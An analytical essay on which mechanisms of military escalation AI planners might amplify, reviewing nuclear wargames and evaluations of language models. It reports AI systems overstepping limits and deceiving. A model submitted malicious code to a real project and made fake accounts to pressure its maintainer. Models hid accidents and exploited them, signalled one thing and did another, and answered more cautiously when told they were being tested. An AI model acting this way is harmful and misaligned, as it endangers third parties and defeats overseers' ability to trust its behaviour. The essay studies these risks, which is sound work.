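A separate incident in July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment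 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

None of these models was planning a war, and the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with the released versions. Anthropic's reruns also began partway through a long task, with another model simulating some of the responses, so the percentages may not apply in other settings. In a recreation of the first incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The more general finding, which matters for investigators, is that a model can state a belief that would excuse its action, drop that belief when the evidence changes, and still continue the action.

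Questioning the planner after a strike has a similar weakness, because an official inquiry might get a more reassuring account than the planner would give in private. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

The position of a correction also affects the result. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. If an owner corrects a planner's false belief just before the decision and the planner no longer strikes, the owner may conclude that misperception caused the strike, even though the same correction an hour earlier would have made much less difference. The rerun should therefore put the correct information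 where the false information originally appeared.

A written calculation needs to be tested the same way. If the second planner's log shows a gain of 60 against a loss of 50, the owner can change p₀ from 0.1 to 0.4 and run the planner again. A planner that used the calculation will now find a gain of 30 against a loss of 50 and hold back. If it strikes anyway and produces a new calculation to justify the strike, the original calculation was not the reason for its choice.

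## What simulated crises with language models show about the mechanism

In a simulated crisis, the software records what each model ordered as well as what happened, so researchers can tell a chosen act from an accident. They can also rerun the same crisis with one thing changed.

The best-known early experiment is the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter later adapted. It put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of fictional nations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five showed statistically significant escalation early in the game, although violent and nuclear actions were rare. The experiment revealed little about why the models escalated.

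### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate game. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the larger nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios ranged from a territorial dispute watched by nervous allies to a crisis in which each side heard that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack.

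Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The side whose action was higher on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

The ladder had 30 options. The models saw descriptions in words, while the software used numbers:

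| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base; multiple tactical strikes |
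| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities; a final warning |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The numbers do not rise evenly with violence. A threat to destroy cities scores higher than several actual nuclear strikes.

### Escalation the models chose

Most of the escalation was deliberate. At least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, in 95 per cent of games, and 850 or above in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option any model chose was the return to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves.

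The 95 per cent figure may somewhat overstate chosen nuclear use. It seems to cover every action at 450 or above, which would include threats against cities. It also seems to count each action at the level it reached after any accident, since Payne's totals for all-out war do. The news release from King's College London, where Payne works, uses the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes.

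Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. The rules could explain this more simply. A game could end in a knockout, a surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a settlement. A model that made a concession therefore lost territory and could not get a deal in return.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. In open-ended games its median peak was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight games.

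The decision rule for instrumental escalation predicts a change in this direction, because a deadline lowers the chance of succeeding through restraint. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral rights. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, so nobody can fully isolate the deadline's effect. In one story, each side was told that hesitation meant annihilation, and in another that defeat would destroy its government. The contest over minerals better separates the deadline from the stakes, because it threatened only technological and economic decline, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too.

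Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario included warnings to both sides that an attack was coming. If Gemini would have held back without that warning, its attack would count as a result of misperception under the counterfactual tests.

### Misreading the opponent

Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent then did.

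| Model | Average error, in ladder points | Average lean | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The average errors are hard to interpret because the rungs on this ladder are unevenly spaced. A hundred points cover the whole distance from peace to all-out conventional war, but less than one rung between a tactical nuclear strike and a threat to destroy cities.

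Of the three models, only Gemini clearly shared the tendency to overestimate hostility that Jervis saw in states, and Payne suggests that this may explain its aggressive responses. GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed. In the open-ended games it escalated little while they took territory, so its misperception may have encouraged their escalation more than its own.

Claude forecast well on average but badly misjudged GPT-5.2 under a deadline. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 on the escalation scale), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won.

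Some of the false beliefs came from deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time. Between levels 200 and 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

These errors show that the models misread each other, but not how much of the escalation correct forecasts would have prevented. Measuring that would require replaying the same turns with the forecasts corrected.

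### Accidents in 18 of the 21 games

The software could override any action at 125 or above with an accident that moved it up by one to three rungs. The chance of an accident was 5 per cent if the model had just rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10 per cent if medium and 15 per cent if high. Only the side whose action was changed knew the escalation was unintended.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 86 per cent of the games. That frequency is not evidence about real armed forces, because it results from the rule and from how long the models stayed at nuclear levels. A side that makes ten moves at nuclear levels, each with a 10 per cent risk, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

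Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came about through this rule. GPT-5.2 chose 950 (the final warning) in one game and 725 (multiple tactical strikes) in the other, and an accident raised both to 1,000. Several footnotes in the paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war in these games. The main text and a figure caption contradict them, as does *Shall we play a game?*, where Payne (2026) summarizes the three wars as a couple of accidents and one deliberate choice.

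The accidents had this effect only because GPT-5.2 had already climbed so far. The worst possible accident leads to a nuclear threat from 125, a tactical nuclear strike from 175, and all-out war from 725. From 950, any accident leads to all-out war. If GPT-5.2 understood that its actions could escalate further by accident, these wars resemble brinkmanship. But its reasoning suggests it expected to stay in control, since it described the strikes at 725 as "strictly limited to military targets."

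Accidents may also have provoked deliberate steps later. The game prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever disclosed one, and some planned to exploit the confusion. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "madman" window in which the opponent might think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Opponents treated accidents as evidence of the other side's character. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that its rival had a consistent bias towards escalation.

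A count of accidental wars does not capture these effects. Researchers could measure them by replaying each of the 46 turns many times without the accident and comparing how the games continued.

The tournament did not test the kind of inadvertent escalation that worried Posen. Its options named the level of an attack, so no model could inadvertently threaten nuclear missiles by bombing a radar that also protected them. The results therefore cannot show how common that mechanism would be compared with the others.

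### A wargame in which the players found ways out

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result. League and Dawson, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list.

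In the first version, both sides avoided war, although there were some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

An instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms rules out most compromises. Red's new weapons had not been enough to start a nuclear war, so the instruction seems the more likely cause. Players in the third version also wrote their own moves, so nuclear use can occur without a menu of violent options.

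This evidence is thin, as League and Dawson admit. They ran three cases a few times each. If a version had three runs and none ended in nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the form of the moves, and they do not know which difference mattered.

### Models, training texts or goals

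League and Dawson describe three competing explanations for escalation in these games: the models themselves, their training texts, and the goals in the game.

Payne's best evidence for the first comes from different models playing the same scenario. In a crisis about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 and finished within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either going above 125. The rules and stakes were the same, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves.

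Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. On this account, the training sets a high threshold for violence, but a deadline can push the model past it. Payne cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the training texts to explain why language models escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn and others, are full of threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, where they are unlikely to become training data.

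League and Dawson found one sign that models sometimes repeat what they have read. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. Payne's three models presumably learned from much of the same public writing on strategy, yet they behaved very differently from one another. The training texts may explain the models' similarities, such as their readiness to treat a tactical nuclear strike as just another step in escalation, better than their differences.

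The third explanation fits GPT-5.2's change under deadlines, since the same model faced different conditions for winning. It could also apply to the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which nations had objectives and chose from a menu. Elbaum and Panter found that adding a few sentences reduced escalation, which also suggests that the setup affects escalation. People respond to the scenario too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares language models with human participants in geopolitical simulations, found that both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

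These explanations are compatible. A goal can lead a model to use nuclear weapons only if the model is disposed to pursue the goal that way, and that disposition must come from its training.

### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose to take one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary the goals and the form of the moves separately. The earlier games fill only part of that design:

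| | Players describe their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | League and Dawson's first two versions | No example among these games |
| The game sets the goal | League and Dawson's third version | Payne's tournament, roughly |

Payne's tournament is an imperfect fit because its code included no ultimate objective, although its scenarios described high stakes and sometimes a rule for winning.

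Suppose researchers ran each of the four combinations 100 times. If nuclear weapons were used in about 10 per cent of games in the top row and 70 per cent in the bottom row, the goal would be the main cause. If the rates differed between the columns instead, the main cause would be the menu. High rates in all four combinations would point to the model or the scenario. With this many games, the margin of error on a difference between two combinations would be at most about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a 60-point difference.

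League and Dawson estimate that the experiment would take a few hundred runs of a single model, making it the cheapest of the three studies they propose. It would not show whether the training texts were the cause, because the model's training stays the same throughout. To test that, researchers could further train one copy of an open model on writing about restraint and ending wars, and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then have both play the game. They would also need to repeat the original experiment with other models because, as League and Dawson point out, running one model a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but does not correct its biases.

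### One model in three settings

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other studies from 2026, which makes it possible to compare the same model under very different conditions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 76 crisis scenarios in which each model advised a real nuclear-armed state. The models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every question five times.

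In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha on the final move in a board game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the instructions, Alpha's leaders expected it to win, a launch would bring immediate victory, and Beta could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

| Setting | What GPT-5.2 did |
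|---|---|
| Advice to a real state, five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne's open-ended games | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached 450 or above in every game |
| Touchent's board game, in English | Launched in all 90 runs |

A fixed tendency to start nuclear war could not produce results that vary this much. The instruction to win and the lack of any penalty probably account for much of the last row. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the same goal, rules and guarantee of victory, and it never launched in English when the board game was tied.

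Part of the gap between the benchmark and Payne's tournament arises because the benchmark reports a share of answers, while the tournament reports a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 moves each. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it at least once. Of about 650 moves in Payne's tournament, only 28 were at 450 or above and came before the last turn of a game.

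The benchmark's menu of answers seems not to have distorted single answers very much, though a menu could still matter more in a long game. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and asked models that chose it to give an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to crisis questions. Across all topics, at least one of two reviewers matched 28 of 40 alternatives to the answer the same model usually gave from the menu.

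Which state the models advised made a larger difference. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike never raised a model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. When models advised China in the smaller test, a quarter of their answers cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This suggests that published doctrine influences their advice, as Panda and Reddie argue, although here it encouraged restraint. Jensen and colleagues draw no conclusion about causes and note that some differences between states may be strategically sensible.

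The same model also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once may therefore get a recommendation for a nuclear threat that the same model would not repeat if asked again.

One of the benchmark's scenarios resembles Posen's problem from the victim's side. China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model advises Washington. In the example that Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends threatening to use nuclear weapons unless the strikes stop. This is the kind of reaction that Posen and Acton feared, but it is a single answer to a version of the question that called the situation a possible existential threat and mentioned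 calls for a nuclear strike.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent's main interest was whether the language of a prompt would change the decision. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it did, except when Alpha was losing:

| Alpha's position | Launches, English prompt | Launches, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Tied | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

A second test separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model had to reason. It used only the case in which Alpha was winning easily. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the Japanese prompts, but a poor translation cannot explain this difference, because both sets of runs used the English text.

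The goal and the rules were the same in these conditions, so they cannot explain the difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims, and that models reasoning in Japanese draw on those associations. The models' Japanese explanations are consistent with this, since they often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives, though almost none mentioned Hiroshima. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in English with Alpha winning easily, it launched in 8 per cent of the runs in which it used moral language and 65 per cent of the runs in which it did not. But the model produces its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

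This is some of the best evidence that training texts matter, but it applies to only some models. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was winning easily, but in French and Portuguese it launched every time. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so an instruction that seems unrelated to war can matter as much as the language.

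### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced all three models in Payne's tournament, as Payne expected, and the tournament's percentages may not apply to the newer versions. Tests of later models have used different tasks. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models in a dispute between allies over Greenland. Rates of escalation differed by model, and a prompt about coercion raised the rate for at least one, Mistral Large 3, from about 5 to 21 per cent of rounds. In that game, however, escalation includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure.

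*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Each model gave a rating from 0 to 100 for 32 combinations of high and low levels of four factors: chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost.

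For 17 of the 20 models, the chance of success influenced willingness to go to war more than any other factor, including civilian deaths. That fits instrumental escalation. Average willingness was only about 21, though, so giving a model a coercive aim does not by itself produce high willingness.

Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell to about 7, and every model became less willing. Public support and the chance of success lost influence, while civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 models. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to the benefits of war. Their concern for civilians did not clearly increase overall.

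A safety test could therefore make a planner look more restrained than it would be in use, while a wargame might make it look less restrained. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

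## Which mechanism AI planners would most plausibly amplify

In the simulated crises, language models mostly escalated by choice, but the games gave them few chances to escalate inadvertently or by accident. Payne's rules set the accident rate, and no player could unknowingly blind a nuclear warning radar. The games therefore don't show how the mechanisms would rank in a real force. Ranking them would require estimating how much more often each would cause escalation if an AI planner did work that human staff do now, and researchers have barely measured how often each causes escalation when humans do that work.

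### A skilled planner with a badly stated aim

The first argument that AI planners would most amplify chosen escalation is that software can draft a thousand courses of action where a human staff may draft three. Suppose one candidate plan in 200 scores well only because it does some harm that the objective leaves out, such as wrecking an ally's ports. The chance of drafting at least one such plan is 1.5 per cent with three drafts and more than 99 per cent with a thousand, and a planner that sorts by score will put that plan near the top.

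A more skilled planner would have the same problem, because predicting a consequence more accurately doesn't make it count if the objective gives it no weight. Somebody could fix the objective, but they would first have to notice the gap, and the harm may appear only in plans that nobody had thought of before.

The best reply is that skill improves the peaceful options too. Under the earlier decision rule, the planner that overvalued its aim at 200 struck because the gain of 60 exceeded the loss of 50. Suppose a more capable planner finds a better blockade, or an offer the enemy would accept, raising the chance of success through restraint from 0.4 to 0.6. If it raises the chance of success through a strike only from 0.7 to 0.8, the gain from striking falls to 40 and it holds back, even though it still overvalues its aim.

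Much therefore depends on which options improve faster. The planning tools in use in 2026 mostly find targets, match weapons to them and rank strikes, which suggests that they mainly raise p₁, the chance that a strike succeeds.

Experiments only partly support the argument. League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons after the researchers told one side to settle a dispute on its own terms, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's games with deadlines. Those results suggest that the aim matters. Neither study gave the same aim to weaker and stronger versions of a model, so neither tests the claim about skill.

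### Whether capable models fail the same way each time

If planners fail mostly at random, a badly stated aim matters less and accidents matter more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure dominates. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error left in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average:

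error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

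Models' errors were more random when they reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as random as smaller models' errors or more so, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

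Drafting a war plan takes long reasoning and many steps, so on this evidence an AI planner's failures would often be erratic. If the planner also had authority to act, an erratic strike would be an accident from its government's point of view.

But the tasks had known right answers, and the researchers judged that the stated goal had no meaningful flaw. They worry that if a goal is badly specified, that flaw would come to cause most of the error as greater capability removes other mistakes. The argument about chosen escalation concerns a badly specified goal, which their experiments did not test.

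Random error is also easier to remove from a plan than from an action. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for a system acting in the world, which usually can't undo a step and try again. A planner, however, can write 25 drafts before anyone acts on the plan.

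Suppose that a strike is worth −20 by the government's own values, but a planner with the wrong objective scores it at +10 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 between drafts. Bias² and variance are then both 900, so error-incoherence is 50 per cent. Averaging 25 drafts cuts the variance to 36 and error-incoherence to about 4 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the planner favours the strike changes as follows:

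| Planner's objective | One draft | Average of 25 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the government's values (mean score −20) | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Overvalues the aim (mean score +10) | 63% | 95% |

With the right objective, averaging nearly eliminates the mistake. With the wrong one, it makes the mistake nearly certain.

Newer models have replaced the closed models in this study, and later tests show both systematic and erratic failures. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of recreations of one hacking incident, which is too regular to be noise. GPT-5.2 often gave different answers to the same crisis question.

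### Bad information and hurried people

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, locate the danger in the information that reaches leaders. On their account, an AI system can supply false, misleading or out-of-context material faster than people can digest it, and ordinary human weaknesses can then lead to nuclear war. This can happen without the system launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm.

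A higher volume of reports can do damage even if the software is as accurate as the people it replaces. Suppose a staff can check 20 reports an hour and one report in 100 is false. If software raises the flow from 20 reports an hour to 200, the staff leave 180 unchecked each hour, and on average nearly two of those are false.

Haste then makes it harder to recover. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points to a documented tendency for leaders to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days, but the group had time to discard them.

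A real incident also supports this position. Lillis and Cohen reported the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, and there is no comparable public account of an AI planner choosing to widen a war. But one incident doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and the *Yinhe* case shows that similar ones happen without chatbots.

The measurements that Slovic and Lin describe in most detail concern a different weakness, which they call psychic numbing, meaning that feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million.

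When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, whose 100,000 deaths looked moderate by comparison.

These participants knew the death tolls but gave them too little weight, which is closer to chosen escalation than to misperception. Their answers also changed with the list of options, which matters for planning software. An AI planner that adds an extreme option for completeness could make a slightly less extreme one more attractive without recommending either. This is an inference from the survey, which involved no AI and polled members of the public rather than officials.

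### Speed, entangled forces and Talmadge's reply

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation (the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive doctrine) to AI. Better guidance and sensing let conventional weapons threaten more of what a nuclear force depends on. Faster operations also give the victim less time to decide whether the loss of a shared command centre is the start of a disarming attack. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut that to less than ten.

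Johnson adds that the target's beliefs about the attacker's abilities matter more than the abilities themselves. Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Use-or-lose pressure could therefore rise in Beijing because of a system that works badly or that the Pentagon never bought.

Johnson's article draws on theory and past crises and doesn't measure the effect of AI. Caitlin Talmadge, whose work on China takes inadvertent escalation seriously, examined three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) to see how much earlier technologies had mattered. She found little sign that new technology was the main cause of escalation that would otherwise not have happened. It was sometimes necessary but rarely sufficient. In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises her argument that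 technology can speed up pressures that come from separate political and military choices.

One case is MC 48, the 1954 strategy in which NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, the technology for carrying out the threat was still rudimentary when NATO adopted the strategy. By the time it had improved enough, policymakers were becoming more cautious. If new weapons drove escalation, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

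South Asian Voices accepts most of this but doubts that it fully applies to India and Pakistan. The two countries are neighbours that trust each other little and often clash at the border, so a new weapon that seems to reward striking first may do more harm there than such weapons did between Washington and Moscow.

Talmadge's history is good evidence against blaming wars on faster missiles. It is weaker evidence about AI planners, because they can propose the campaign in which weapons are used. If a staff adopts an offensive plan because the software ranked it first, the software has helped to make the strategy that Talmadge treats as the deeper cause.

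In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a talk on work in progress, Talmadge (2023) argued that where new technology and escalation were linked, policymakers had usually created the link on purpose. If the pattern holds for AI, some of the danger expected from inadvertent escalation would come from chosen escalation instead. A government that wants to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces will ask its AI planner for ways to do it.

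### The case that AI changes little, or helps

AI Frontiers argues that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It says leaders don't give away their most important decision, and armies have little need for AI in a launch because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This argument is persuasive about launch orders, but the danger Posen describes begins with conventional strikes. AI Frontiers also reports that the United States and Israel used AI heavily for such strikes in Iran.

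Leo Keay makes a more hopeful argument in the RUSI essay *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. He ran hundreds of simulations under varying conditions, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose in the theatre, not when its state was collapsing. It usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions about the nuclear threshold in tabletop exercises.

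He wants planners to use such simulations to map how a crisis could develop, and opposes delegating nuclear decisions. A commander could learn from such a map that a popular plan leads to nuclear use in many more runs than its rival. But the map could encourage a commander to try a limited nuclear strike, because the simulated ones seldom led to all-out war. The essay gives no frequencies, and running more simulations doesn't correct a model's biases.

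*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports a randomised experiment on how people respond to a rival's AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces.

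Purple followed a script that began with a crisis, moved to limited strikes on the ally, and then to conventional attacks across the theatre that hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

| What CSIS compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity of the first response | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Mildest signals chosen in the first round | 10 | 4 |
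| Mid-level signals chosen in the first round | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Players' ratings of nuclear risk | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Military response to the theatre-wide attack | Limited strikes | Significantly stronger, but still conventional |

CSIS's experiment doesn't support its broad conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Every group faced a rival with AI, and the experiment varied what players knew about Purple's software, not whether software planned Green's moves. The sample was also small. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages could be as large as 36 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on nuclear risk.

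The behaviour measured in the games favours the argument about misperception. Experienced participants who didn't understand a rival's AI retaliated harder, and some reasoned that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know.

### What better perception would and wouldn't fix

CSIS also reasonably points out that warnings about AI often ignore the calming effect of better information. Johnson also accepts that AI could help a warning system reject false alarms, and thinks it might help most in countries with poorer satellites and radars. China, for example, might become better able to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. Messmer likewise thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks.

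In the decision rule, better perception corrects the estimates of p₀, the chance of success through restraint, and r, the risk of a harmful response. It would have stopped the planner that mistook an exercise for an attack and the one that didn't know the command centre had a nuclear role. It would not have stopped the planner whose objective overvalued its aim.

Accurate perception can even create a reason to attack. According to *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, hardening and concealment have made a disarming first strike impossible. States bury missiles under concrete, or hide them in forests and under the sea. Software that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data could make the hidden missiles easier to find.

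Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 88% |
| 95% | 36% | 64% |
| 99% | 82% | 18% |

Suppose retaliation by any surviving launcher counts as a loss of 10,000, and ending the enemy's nuclear threat is worth 3,000. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is about 8,800 and the planner does not recommend the attack. At 99 per cent, the expected loss is about 1,800 and the planner recommends it, without having made any mistake about the enemy. If the true figure were 90 per cent and the planner used 99, it would recommend the attack despite an 88 per cent chance of retaliation. No peacetime exercise could fully test which figure was right.

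The other side can make the same calculation. Years before language models entered military planning, RAND workshops concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could badly undermine a state's sense of security (Government Executive, 2018). A government that fears for its launchers might disperse them, build more or loosen control over firing them. The danger is greatest for countries with small arsenals and few submarines.

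### How the ranking changes with the conditions

No experiment has varied all the conditions that matter here, so the entries below are inferences from the decision rule and the evidence above.

| Change in conditions | Chosen escalation | Misperception | Inadvertent escalation through entangled forces | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner selects strikes instead of advising | Rises, because nobody weighs the costs its objective omits | Rises, because nobody asks for the source | Rises, because nobody reviews the cumulative damage | Rises, because faulty choices take effect |
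| Capability goes from weak to superhuman | Rises if the aim is badly stated | Falls for facts, less for intentions | Falls if the planner has the data and its objective counts the harm | Falls per decision |
| Both sides use AI planners | Could go either way | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The aim is open-ended instead of bounded | Rises most | Rises, because the enemy expects the worst | Rises as the target list grows | Rises with the number of strikes |

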